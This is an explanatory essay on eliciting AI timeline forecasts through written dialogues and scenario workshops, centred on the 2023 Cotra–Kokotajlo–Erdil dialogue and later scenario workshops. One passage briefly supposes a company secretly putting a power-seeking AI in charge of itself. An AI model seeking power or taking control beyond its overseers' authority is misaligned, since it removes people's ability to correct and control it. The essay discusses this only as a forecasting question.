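# Dialogues and Written Scenarios as Ways of Eliciting AI Timeline Forecasts

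## What is an AI timeline forecast, and what would count as improving one?

An AI timeline forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Forecasters disagree about these dates by decades. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, has contrasted Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything within two or three years, with economists such as William Nordhaus, who thought it might take more than a hundred. Since 2021, a small group of forecasters has tried to uncover the reasoning behind such estimates through two written exercises. In a structured dialogue, people who disagree question each other in writing. In a scenario exercise, each forecaster writes a dated account of how they expect events to unfold. The organisers hope these exercises improve forecasts, but a forecast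 can improve in several ways, and the most important one takes years to check.

### Milestones and dates

A full timeline forecast is a probability distribution over dates. The forecaster gives some probability to the milestone arriving in 2027, some to 2028 and so on, and some to the far future or never. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. The spread is how widely the probability is distributed around that date.

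The milestone needs an operationalisation, a wording precise enough that people can later agree whether AI has reached it. In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, in *AI Timelines*, asked three researchers when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years, Ajeya Cotra, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Ege Erdil, of Epoch, gave 40. The words "be able to" matter because a system may be capable of a job for years before any employer uses it for that job. Erdil thought that even perfect software copies of a productive human being would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, because people would not start using them at once.

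Much apparent disagreement about dates comes from forecasters using different milestones. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate AI research in 2029, to be able to do 99% of remote jobs in 2031, and to reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work) in 2032. She can truthfully give any of these years as her timeline. A colleague with the same expectations but a different milestone in mind will seem to disagree with her by up to three years.

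Writing in Planned Obsolescence in 2026, Cotra argued that a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of anyone whose timelines run to only a few years. She distinguished three thresholds for AI in a field of work. At "adequacy", AIs could make at least some progress without humans. At "parity", losing the AIs would slow the field more than losing the humans. At "supremacy", the field's output would rise if the humans left. For AI research, she guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. Her forecast could therefore be reported as "two years" or "five years", depending on the threshold. In an interview for Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she said that a still later milestone, AI that can sustain itself without people, was more likely than not within ten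 years.

Loose wording can also change the probability a forecaster gives for a fixed date. In the 2023 dialogue, Erdil put 95% on "AGI by 2027" in an imagined future where AI was doing basically all the work at a leading AI company. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI with something like the breadth of human ability.) Another participant objected that the passage might mean only that AI was doing the machine-learning research. Erdil replied that on that reading he might move only a little, or not at all, from the 30% he had given for the previous stage of the story.

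A forecast may also depend on an unstated condition. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo now belongs, had implied in its supplementary notes that its dates allowed for slowdowns with non-technical causes, such as government intervention, but some of its forecasters were assuming no such slowdown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) redefined the group's dates to describe what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. To estimate when the milestone will actually arrive, a reader has to allow for delays caused by politics and caution.

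### What a bare number leaves out

Elicitation means drawing out what a person believes in a form that others can read, question and compare. A single year is a poor record of a belief, as Erdil's median of 40 years shows. Kokotajlo pressed him to explain why the remaining engineering should take thirty years after 2030, rather than three or three hundred. Erdil answered that he had no such expectation and was only giving his median. He saw a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. He said that his median was "essentially just expressing the betting odds I would accept based on intuition". Anyone who had heard only "40 years" would have thought he was predicting something for the 2060s and missed that he was mostly expressing uncertainty.

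A fuller record of a forecast would include the wording of the milestone, the range of uncertainty, the reasons, and the observations that would change the forecaster's mind. Some forecasters give a probability by a fixed date, which at least makes their uncertainty visible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a probability of a bit below 30%, up from around 15%, that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028. It describes these guesses as "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that they shift on further thought. This is a problem for elicitation, because if a person has no settled probability before being asked, the asking partly creates the answer, and a different exercise on another day might have produced a different one.

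### Senses of "improvement"

The most visible change in a forecast is a shift in its median, which doesn't by itself show that the forecast has improved. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that of his colleague Eli Lifland from early 2032 to mid-2030. (The milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software.) Their reasons included faster growth in the length of the coding tasks that AI systems could complete. Forecasters should revise their forecasts when evidence arrives, but a vivid story or a persuasive colleague could shift a median just as good evidence could.

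An update can also widen or narrow the distribution. In the August 2026 update, a model gave 70% for an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Brendan Halstead, another member of the group, thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident, because three methods of extrapolation had given him nearly the same date. But he had supplied the guesses that went into all three, and the group conceded that its members might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three separate teams.

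A narrower forecast can easily be worse than a wider one, though people tend to feel it is better. Suppose two forecasters share a median of 2030, but one puts 40% on that year and 1% on 2036, while the other puts 10% on 2030 and 5% on 2036. The narrower forecast is much better if the milestone arrives in 2030, but worse if it arrives in 2036, which the first forecaster had almost ruled out.

A person's probabilities should also be consistent with one another. The chance of reaching a milestone by 2035 can't be lower than the chance by 2030, and conditional credences, the probabilities a person would hold after learning whether some event happened, should average out to the credence held now, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Someone who gives a milestone 20%, and who would say 60% after a certain breakthrough and 10% without it, must think the breakthrough 20% likely, because 0.2 ×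 60% + 0.8 × 10% = 20%. If on reflection he thinks the breakthrough is as likely as not, he must either raise his forecast to 35% or revise one of the other numbers. Writing things out may well expose such conflicts, but a forecast can still be wrong after they are resolved.

Convergence can reduce forecasters' average error without improving both forecasts. If one forecaster says 10%, another says 50%, and both say 30% after a long talk, their average squared error falls by 0.04 whatever happens. This result holds only if they meet at the average, and even then one of the two forecasts always gets worse. If they instead adopt the view of whoever argues best, their average error can rise. Two people may also come to understand each other's reasons thoroughly without changing their forecasts, which is useful to them and their readers but leaves the accuracy of both forecasts unchanged.

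Of these outcomes, only accuracy is improvement in the strict sense, but the organisers of scenario exercises have mostly claimed other benefits. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* (2024) lists four things that writing a scenario may do: clarify the writer's views, bring up new considerations, communicate views to others, and put a qualitative forecast on record for later comparison with events. Only the last concerns accuracy, and it is a way to check accuracy, not raise it. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) was an effort to collect short future histories of AI, partly to test whether abstract views have plausible concrete instances. Its organisers also hoped that a wide range of stories would reduce bias in thinking about the future, which is a claim about accuracy that could be tested, at least in principle.

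### Scoring, and the long wait for an answer

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number, and lower numbers are better in the two rules used here. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The log loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened.

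| Stated probability | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it does not | Log loss if it happens | Log loss if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |

Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. The rules differ in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If a forecaster gives 1% to something that then happens, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log loss is 4.61, and it would rise without limit as the stated probability approached zero.

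One event gives very little evidence about which forecaster is better. If the true chance was 20%, the person who said 10% was closer and has the better expected Brier score, 0.17 against 0.25. But one time in five the event happens, and the person who said 50% scores much better. It would take about 64 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap between the two to reach twice its standard error, a common rough threshold for telling a real difference from luck. Calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, also takes many questions to measure, because checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time requires a good number of 70% forecasts from the same person. Calibration alone doesn't show much skill, since a forecaster who gives every question the same long-run average can be calibrated without being able to tell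 one case from another.

Timeline forecasts supply almost no such questions. The medians from 2023 were late 2027 for Kokotajlo, around 2036 for Cotra and around 2065 for Erdil, so none of those dates had arrived by October 2026. If 2027 ends without the milestone, that will not settle much, because Kokotajlo gave that outcome about even odds. There is also only one history to observe, and the questions that could be drawn from it (has AI automated research, has it automated remote work) are too closely related to count as anything near 64 independent trials.

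Older forecasts show how slow the feedback is. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would come in 2010. In 1999, eleven years before that prediction could be checked, he changed the date to 2040. People still disagree about how good his original forecast was. In the 2023 dialogue, Cotra thought Moravec was "looking super good" because he had tied progress to computing power. Erdil, who knew of the prediction only second-hand, replied that if Cotra's own median proved right, Moravec would have been off by about a factor of two on how long AGI would take.

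Forecasters therefore fall back on questions that can be answered sooner. One group that ran a version of the scenario workshop had its members predict scores on seven AI benchmarks for 31 January 2025, which gave them predictions they could check. Kokotajlo uses a written scenario in a similar way. The method is to write down a detailed course of events, wait, estimate how fast real events are unfolding relative to it, and adjust the later dates to match. By the August 2026 update, progress was running at roughly 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario that he and others published in 2025. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

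Checks like these are much better than nothing, but they are only proxies for what people want to know. A forecaster may predict next year's benchmark scores very well and still be wrong about how far those scores are from an AI that can run a research laboratory. The pace calculation also assumes that progress, which has so far moved at three-quarters of the scenario's speed, will continue at that rate through the later stages, where the forecasters disagree most.

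*Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) invited people to write plausible future histories, criticise each other's and revise them. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* (2021) for that event, one year at a time, taking each year as given when he wrote the next. His dialogue with Cotra and Erdil followed in November 2023. In workshops held from 2024 onward, each participant wrote a scenario in stages and others said how it would change their forecasts.

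## How did the 2023 dialogue between Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil work?

Habryka, who helps run the discussion site LessWrong, invited the three forecasters because each had spent at least hundreds of hours on AI timelines and they still disagreed by decades. They argued in writing on the site for three hours while he moderated. Cotra and Kokotajlo did most of the arguing in the first half, and both questioned Erdil in the second.

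LessWrong had opened its dialogue tool to all users only that autumn. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) explains that a few invited people write in one shared document and can watch each other's sentences appear. Anyone may start drafting a reply before someone else has finished, as long as they let that person publish first. Participants can't talk over each other, and they can quote the exact sentence they are answering, which Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil did constantly. The drawback for forecasting is that people don't answer independently, because whoever gives a number last has already seen the others.

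### The questions and the opening moves

Habryka set two questions to keep the argument grounded. One was the remote-jobs question described earlier, and the other was in what year humanity or its descendants would use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. He conceded that neither was a good measure of AI risk, and that for most people both dates would fall later than whatever they meant by "my timelines", but he thought the questions would still bring out most of the differences.

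Each participant submitted a probability distribution for each question, and Habryka put the graphs at the top of the page with a warning that they were very rough, especially at the two ends. The medians for remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord overlaid those three curves and pointed out that they have the same kind of shape, stretched by different amounts, and overlap a good deal. He thought that mixing the three would be a reasonable choice for a reader. The medians alone make the forecasts look less compatible than they were.

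The participants dropped the energy question early on. Erdil said that he was generally sceptical of arguments for wild conclusions, and that this mattered most for a thousandfold rise in energy use within 10 or 20 years. He could imagine compelling stories both for and against such a rise, and found it hard to judge how much either should change his view. One of the others thought this sort of scepticism was a poor guide compared with models and debates, and suggested that they talk about remote jobs instead, which Erdil agreed to do.

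Habryka first asked all three which of their own beliefs the other two most disagreed with, which is a good way to find out whether people understand each other. Kokotajlo said he didn't understand Erdil's views very well yet, but he described several disagreements with Cotra. He thought that training an AGI would take less computing power ("compute") than she did, by a few factors of ten, and he put less weight on comparisons with the human brain. He also doubted that an AI would need much training on long tasks, where feedback takes months. He expected that a vast amount of training on short tasks, plus a little on long ones, would be enough.

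Cotra replied that she now agreed with Kokotajlo on both points. The disagreement he had thought was their main one had largely disappeared before the dialogue began, and she turned out to have other reasons for her longer timeline. Without the exchange, he would presumably have kept arguing against a position she no longer held.

Habryka also asked how far the distributions allowed for governments and companies deliberately slowing things down. Kokotajlo admitted he had assumed this would add no more than a year. He had spent so long arguing with people who disagreed with him by decades that the point had never seemed worth investigating. Cotra had included such delays in a long tail of ways for things to go slowly, though she mostly pictured ordinary regulation and public-relations worries. Erdil had no specific delays in mind and was allowing for factors he might have missed. The three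 distributions were therefore not quite comparable, and the graphs alone did not show this.

### The search for cruxes

A crux is a belief or possible observation that would change a person's conclusion if it turned out otherwise. Habryka suggested one possible crux. Until recently, AI companies had spent little on training relative to their means, so they could scale up quickly just by spending more. Forecasters call this room for quick growth a compute overhang. Cotra expected a single training run to cost tens of billions of dollars within three or four years. After that, more compute would require new data centres, chip factories and equipment to put in them, and growth would slow. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace 99% of remote workers would arrive before the overhang ran out, while Kokotajlo thought this more likely than not.

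Suppose, for example, that compute grows tenfold every year for three years and then tenfold every four years. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a thousand times today's compute will expect it in three years, while one who thinks it needs a hundred thousand times will expect it in eleven. If the early pace continued, the second forecaster would expect it in five. Habryka noted that the overhang could make Cotra's and Kokotajlo's views look further apart on a graph than they were. Kokotajlo accepted that they disagreed about whether the overhang was big enough, but said the reasons for that disagreement were the ones they were already discussing.

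Much of that discussion was about practical obstacles the participants called "schlep", the tedious work of turning an impressive model into something useful. Cotra had repeatedly overestimated how fast this would go, and the products of 2023 were about what she had pictured for 2021. She also said that language models were poor at learning new skills from material in the prompt and could fail badly on strange or hostile inputs. She considered neither weakness fatal, but each meant that developers would need larger models or more tinkering. She argued that when the question is whether something will take four years or longer, doubt about any part of it pushes the estimate towards "longer", because there is little room to push it the other way. One of the others asked why the same argument wouldn't apply to twenty years. She thought it might, but said there were many more examples of big,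 difficult, society-wide changes happening over twenty years than over four.

Kokotajlo granted a good part of this. He now thought he had been wrong to expect at least one company to pursue the fastest route to AGI wholeheartedly. He reckoned that this pushed AGI back by a few years but didn't change how much compute it would need. He argued that a company can use a rough tool in its own research long before the tool is fit for the public, and that by the time an AI could work as a remote engineer, it could do much of the tedious work itself. He was on a team at OpenAI that developed new capabilities, and he guessed that AI engineers thinking at ten times human speed could make the team about ten times faster. Habryka wondered how much this would help if progress came mostly from compute, since engineers at an AI company can't speed up chip production. Kokotajlo answered that roughly half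 of past progress had come from better algorithms.

Cotra thought that a system that at first looked like an AI engineer would fall well short of a tenfold speed-up, and that the full gain would come only after people had reorganized their work around it. Kokotajlo concluded that they agreed qualitatively but disagreed quantitatively, and Cotra thought that was basically right. This was an awkward result for an exercise meant to find cruxes, because there was no single claim left for either of them to refute.

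The participants were more successful in finding a test for transfer, the ability to carry skills over to unfamiliar tasks. Human brains, for example, evolved for life on the savannah but can also run companies. Cotra thought language models had nothing like this ability, and Erdil thought its absence was a large part of why AI would not soon replace people across the economy. In the test, developers would train an AI on platform games and point-and-click adventures, then see whether it could play a first-person shooter, a genre new to it, decently after about an hour of practice. Erdil said that if he saw an AI do this in 2025, he would probably move substantially towards the others' views.

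All three approved Habryka's closing summary of how they would respond to such a demonstration. Erdil's timelines would become more like Cotra's, and Cotra's more like Kokotajlo's, while Kokotajlo did not regard it as a crux for himself. In his introduction to the published dialogue, Habryka says more loosely that all three would move substantially. Cotra was unsure whether strong transfer would arrive soon and leaned slightly towards thinking it would not. She expected the first AI engineers to have coding instincts trained into them, as grizzly bears are born with an instinct for catching salmon. AI of that sort could greatly accelerate AI research without ever passing the video-game test, so she would have learned a lot from a pass but little from a failure.

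Erdil's median was also long because he doubted the kind of model that Cotra and Kokotajlo both used, in which the date of AGI depends on how much compute it needs and when that much will be available. No demonstration in the next few years could have settled this doubt. He gave a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back on such a model and find it had captured all or most of what mattered. Assuming the model was right, he roughly agreed with Cotra, but if it was wrong he saw no other clear path to AGI, and his timelines became far longer.

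Erdil could have a median of 40 years even if half of his distribution were the same as Cotra's. Suppose hers gave an 80% chance within 40 years. The other half of his would then have to give a 20% chance, because 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. Two people could agree on almost everything about how scaling works and still have medians of 13 and 40 years.

Cotra thought that 50% was too low. She argued that the idea that AI gets more capable with more compute covers many possible routes, from assistants built on language models to simulating evolution, and that recent history should have raised anyone's confidence in it. Erdil answered that he could easily be missing something important, even if each specific possibility he could name was unlikely. For example, he had once accepted an argument that used the compute needed to rerun evolution as an upper limit on the compute needed for AGI. He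 later realised that the argument did not correct for the fact that only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make the estimate. The correction turned out not to matter, but it could have, and he had not anticipated it. He said he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs.

### Erdil's median world

By this point Cotra had told Kokotajlo that his scenario made sense to her, but that other scenarios were possible and his timetable left little room for delay. They disagreed about how much delay to add, an argument over Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo answered that he would change his mind if he found other scenarios more plausible, and invited the other participants to sketch some. They then moved from arguing about considerations to writing out scenarios, starting with Erdil.

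In his median world, AI companies keep scaling up until their training runs use 10²⁸ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, in perhaps 5 to 10 years. Supply constraints then make further scaling increasingly difficult, and progress in software slows along with it. AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years. Image generation becomes more reliable, and models handle more complicated coding without mistakes. In ten years a single AI company might earn around $30 billion a year. The industry looks much like the technology industry of 2023, valuable but not transformative, though Erdil would not have been surprised by a mild acceleration of economic growth. (Progress had outrun parts of this sketch by early 2025.)

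Because the sketch was specific, Kokotajlo could ask what would go wrong if someone in 2030 tried to use these systems as engineers at OpenAI. Erdil suggested that they might lose track of long chains of reasoning, fail to debug complex code that ran too slowly, or have poor intuitions about which research was promising. Kokotajlo thought that current systems had all these faults, that the faults would shrink rapidly within a few years, and that AI could speed up research a great deal even without good research judgement. He also asked what would happen if a company in 2030 deliberately built a power-seeking AI and secretly put it in charge. Erdil answered that nothing notable would happen, because the AI of 2030 would not be capable enough to manage an AI company.

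Erdil added that the tests people use for AGI would give conflicting results in his median world. An AI might pass for human in casual conversation and still be unable to do an ordinary job. He also warned that because he was so uncertain, his median world was not particularly representative of the outcomes he considered plausible, especially on dates.

Cotra found both Kokotajlo's and Erdil's median worlds plausible. She put about a 25% chance on a future at least as fast as Kokotajlo's and about a 15% chance on one at least as slow as Erdil's.

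### Kokotajlo's six stages

Near the end, Kokotajlo posted a scenario in six dated stages and asked the others what their credence in "AGI by 2027" would be after each stage if the scenario were coming true. Their answers are the most precise record the dialogue produced.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | November 2023 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
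| 1 | First quarter of 2024 | A company releases a better model than OpenAI's GPT-4, able to work a computer from screenshots | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | Third quarter of 2024 | Further training makes it a general assistant that can work unattended in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | First quarter of 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
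| 4 | Third quarter of 2025 | A newer model keeps learning from its users, millions treat it as a co-worker, and AI researchers reportedly become about twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | First quarter of 2026 | The next version does basically all the research at its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | Third quarter of 2026 | Superintelligent AGI arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last row is true by definition, since stage 6 is AGI. Cotra said her updates were fairly even because the whole story seemed plausible to her. Most of her doubt was about whether each stage would take more compute or more tedious work than Kokotajlo had allowed for. She had predicted earlier that she would find any such story plausible but give it a probability two to five times smaller than his, and her starting credence was two and a half times smaller.

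Erdil's 6% is a little lower than one would expect from his own account. If he gave half his weight to a model that led him roughly to Cotra's view, his estimate should have been about half of her 20%, or 10%. But both figures are rough, and the question had changed from remote jobs to AGI, so the mismatch may mean very little.

### The credences as odds

Odds are better than percentages for comparing updates made from different starting points. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 75% means odds of 3 and 20% means odds of 0.25. Under Bayes' rule, a person updates on evidence by multiplying their odds by a ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the event will happen divided by its probability if the event won't. This ratio measures how strongly they take the evidence to count for or against the event, whatever they believed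 before.

Erdil went from 30% to 95% between stages 4 and 5. His odds rose from 0.43 to 19, so the multiplier is about 44. The same calculation for every step gives this table.

| Step | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Stage 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Stage 2 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Stage 3 to 4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Stage 4 to 5 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 44 |

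Kokotajlo and Erdil multiplied their odds by almost the same amounts at each of the first three steps. At stage 2, both roughly doubled their odds, although Kokotajlo's probability rose by 15 percentage points and Erdil's by 6. Over the first four stages, Kokotajlo's odds rose 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold. The three largely agreed about what those developments would mean, but they started from different probabilities.

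The exercise was meant to find observations that would bring the forecasters together, but nothing in the first four stages would have done so for Kokotajlo and Erdil. Both would have become more confident of AGI by 2027, but their odds would have differed by a factor of about 21 after stage 4, compared with about 16 at the start.

At stage 5 they suddenly agree. Erdil's multiplier of 44 means he thought AI that had reached stage 4 was 44 times as likely to reach stage 5 in a world with AGI by 2027 as in one without it. This implies that, in a world without AGI by 2027, he gave AI that had reached stage 4 at most about a 1 in 44 chance of reaching stage 5. Cotra's largest multiplier before her last was only 3. Odds near 100% are very sensitive to rounding, so Erdil's multiplier would have been 37 if he had said 94% and 56 if he had said 96%, but rounding alone could not bring it close to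 the other multipliers.

### How likely could the scenario have been?

Nobody asked the participants how probable they thought the scenario itself was. Their answers nevertheless set an upper limit on it. Write A for AGI by 2027 and S for the event that stages 1 to *k* all happen. The probability of A can't be smaller than the probability that A and S both happen, which is P(S) × P(A given S). Dividing both sides by P(A given S) gives

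P(S) ≤ P(A) ÷ P(A given S).

The chance that the story comes true through stage *k* is at most the starting credence divided by the credence at stage *k*. For Cotra at stage 5, this limit is 20% ÷ 87%, or about 23%.

| Stages that all happen | Kokotajlo, at most | Cotra, at most | Erdil, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 71% | 100% |
| 1 to 2 | 77% | 54% | 50% |
| 1 to 3 | 71% | 40% | 40% |
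| 1 to 4 | 56% | 27% | 20% |
| 1 to 5 | 53% | 23% | 6% |

If Cotra had also said that the first five stages were 40% likely, her beliefs would have been inconsistent, and she would have had to lower that figure, raise her starting credence or accept a smaller update. By the same reasoning, once the world had reached stage 4, Erdil could have given stage 5 a chance of at most 30% ÷ 95%, or about 32%.

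These are ceilings, and the real probabilities must have been lower, because a forecaster reaches the ceiling only by believing that AGI by 2027 is impossible by any other route. As far as anyone can tell, none of the three believed that. Suppose Cotra would still have given AGI by 2027 a 10% chance if the story failed before the end of stage 5. The chance *p* of the story reaching that point must then satisfy 0.87*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.20, which makes *p* about 13%, compared with the ceiling of 23%. A story with five specific developments in five specific quarters would probably deserve an even lower probability.

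The equation also includes the credence a person would hold if a stage did not happen, which Kokotajlo never asked for. The credences for the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, must average out to the person's current credence. If Cotra gave stage 1 a 50% chance, her rise from 20% to 28% if it happened would imply a fall to 12% if early 2024 brought no such model. A table that included these lower credences would have been more useful, since dated scenarios usually get something wrong.

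### "Literally one bit"

Midway through, Cotra remarked that arguing about whether Kokotajlo's scenario had a 25% or 50% chance was hard because the difference was "literally one bit of evidence". A bit is a factor of two, so she was right about the ratio of the probabilities. But evidence multiplies odds, which triple from 1:3 to 1:1, so the difference is about 1.58 bits.

If the scenario came true, the person who said 50% would beat the person who said 25% by one bit of log loss. If it failed, the person who said 25% would win by 0.58 bits, because they gave failure a 75% chance, one and a half times the other person's 50%.

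Cotra's practical point holds on either measure. She said, in effect, that it is easy to find a consideration that might change a forecast by a factor of two or three, and hard to argue about whether it really should change it that much. But a factor of three is large. It exactly matches her own step from stage 3 to stage 4, so moving her that far would have taken a world in which AI doubled the productivity of AI researchers. Erdil and Kokotajlo started about four bits apart.

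### Where the numbers break down

Erdil's 95% at stage 5 depends on how he read the ambiguous wording described earlier. He took the AI to be doing nearly all the work of running the company. If it was doing only the research, he might have stayed at 30%. His multiplier would then fall from 44 to about 1, and his ceiling for the first five stages would rise from 6% to 20%. Stage 5 was the only observation in the scenario that seemed to bring him and Kokotajlo together, but on this reading Erdil would be at 30% and Kokotajlo at 95%.

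Stage 3 has a similar problem. Its AI can play some video games decently on the first try, which sounds close to the demonstration that Erdil had said would move him substantially, yet his odds rose by a factor of only 1.3. How far they should have risen depends on how different those games are from the ones in the AI's training, which Kokotajlo had not specified. One participant assumed they would be mostly similar, and in that case Erdil's small update makes sense. If they were very different, he should have given a much higher number.

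"AGI by 2027" was no better defined. It was neither of Habryka's two opening questions, and Kokotajlo's stage 6 lets each reader use their favourite definition of AGI. The deadline is also unclear. Kokotajlo's starting credence of 50% fits his median of late 2027 only if "by 2027" means by the end of that year. The table also doesn't show what the participants would have said if a stage had arrived six months late, leaving less time before the deadline.

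They also answered in sequence, with Kokotajlo posting his credences alongside the question, Erdil replying, and Cotra answering last. Their numbers differ too much for anyone to have copied, but seeing the earlier answers may have moved the later ones towards or away from them. Kokotajlo said he was not confident in his answer, and at least two participants complained that the vague stages made the question hard.

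Kokotajlo also hoped people could compare the scenario with events over the next three years, though one of the others doubted that anyone could tell whether the stages had happened. In January 2025 a reader asked Kokotajlo whether the scenario had been his main prediction. He replied that it had never been his median scenario, but a thought experiment to find out how people would update. His median at the time was 2027, only about a year later than the scenario, but scoring the scenario's dates as his forecast would still be a mistake. His 53% upper limit for the first five stages likewise only follows from his other answers, and he never claimed that the story was that likely.

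Habryka collected forecast distributions before the three-hour dialogue but not after it, so it is unknown whether the dialogue changed or improved anyone's forecast. The participants report learning things about each other, and one was surprised to hear that Cotra did not expect strong transfer soon, but this is evidence only of better understanding.

The exercise was also one-sided. Three people gave credences for a world in which AGI arrives in 2026, but nobody gave any for Erdil's median world, which he had written out about an hour earlier. Doing so would have required Kokotajlo to say which uneventful year would first make him doubt his timeline. One of the closing messages suggested a symmetrical version, in which several people would each write a sequence of events and the others would say how they would update. Kokotajlo soon drafted a plan for one.

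## How is a scenario-writing workshop run, and what did participants value?

The plan Kokotajlo posted on 10 November 2023 combined the staged question from the dialogue with a writing exercise he had helped organise two years earlier. In the workshops that followed, participants liked the writing more than the questioning, and by January 2025 the organisers had dropped most of the questioning.

### The vignettes workshop of 2021

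Kokotajlo and Katja Grace held the AI Impacts workshop online on 25 and 26 June 2021, for about six hours each day. The plan was to write short histories, which the organisers called vignettes, have them criticised, revise them, and repeat the cycle. A critic might object, for example, that the US government would surely have done something by that point in the story, or ask why and how twenty nations would promise each other not to build a certain kind of AI. Participants didn't need literary skill or even realistic views, and they could come just to criticise.

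AI Impacts' rule was to repeat this cycle until criticisms about realism subsided. Criticism may subside because the story has become more plausible, but a writer can also silence critics by deleting the details they objected to, and critics won't raise a problem they all overlook. AI Impacts also had no systematic way of choosing which futures to write about, so even if most of its vignettes ended badly, that would be very little evidence of how likely a bad ending was.

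A vignette didn't need dates either. *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, a forum copy of the 2021 announcement, includes a sample by a commenter in which AI produces ideologies so persuasive that ideologues crowd out real researchers and chip-making declines. The story is easy to argue with, but it gives no year and so contains no timeline forecast. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* (Sun, 2025), Kokotajlo warned that his memory of the workshop was rusty, but he recalled that people had understood the task in very different ways. Some, like him, wrote dated timelines starting in the present. Many others invented a character and described a day in her life in 2035, in which she might talk to her AI husband.

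### Kokotajlo's plan

The November 2023 plan made such misunderstandings less likely. Two to four people would spend one to three hours writing, each producing a median or modal scenario in dated stages. A median scenario describes the middle of the range of futures the writer expects. A modal scenario is the one the writer thinks is more likely than any other of similar detail, though it may still be improbable. The participants would ask each other clarifying questions and then give credences for every stage of every scenario.

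The clarifying questions would have addressed the vague stages of the 2023 dialogue, and having everyone write a scenario would have made the exercise less one-sided.

The drawback was that participants would have to answer many difficult questions. In the dialogue, each person gave seven credences, all about one story. If four people each wrote six stages, each person would have to give 24 credences, 96 in total, before the group discussed any of them. Each stage would also be new to the three people who hadn't written it.

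### Five stages and groups of three

In 2024 Eli Lifland and others ran a larger workshop on similar lines. In the first session, each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. In the second, groups of three reviewed, discussed and revised their scenarios. They considered what their median date for superintelligence would be if they had seen another person's scenario come true through a given stage. They answered similar questions about the chances of AI disempowering humanity and of a good future. The third session was for open discussion and more revision, followed by a short time for feedback.

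Asking for a median AGI date can be more informative than asking for a credence in "AGI by 2027", because we learn little from a fixed date about people whose timelines are much longer. Erdil's credence barely changed over the first stages of Kokotajlo's story, and we might have learned more from his median. But a conditional median is easy to misread, because it reflects both the evidence in that stage of the story and the time that has passed by then.

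Suppose a participant gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, 50% by the end of 2035 and 60% by the end of 2040. She reads a scenario whose third stage is set at the end of 2030, with no superintelligence yet. If she knew only that it hadn't arrived by then, she would rule out the first 20% and split the remaining 80% in half. Her new median would be the year her original distribution reaches 60%, so it would move from 2035 to 2040. Now suppose her median after reading the stage is 2037. The events in the scenario made her timeline three years shorter than waiting alone would have done, although it is still two years longer than her original one. The group would need to know both differences to interpret her answer.

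Medians are also harder to check for consistency than credences. A forecaster's current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of her conditional credences, but her current median only has to lie between the median she would have if the stage happened and the one she would have if it didn't. Anyone who gives superintelligence less than a 50% chance of ever arriving has no median date, so it is odd to ask them for a scenario that must end in superintelligence.

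Twenty-three people filled out the feedback survey, and nearly all said the workshop was a good use of their time. They generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. The organisers thought a workshop with much more writing and less discussion might be better, and they published their instructions with notes on what they would change. Lifland, speaking for himself, said the event was mostly valuable as a "forcing function", a push to do something people had wanted to do anyway. He suspected a similar format could be substantially more valuable than this first pilot.

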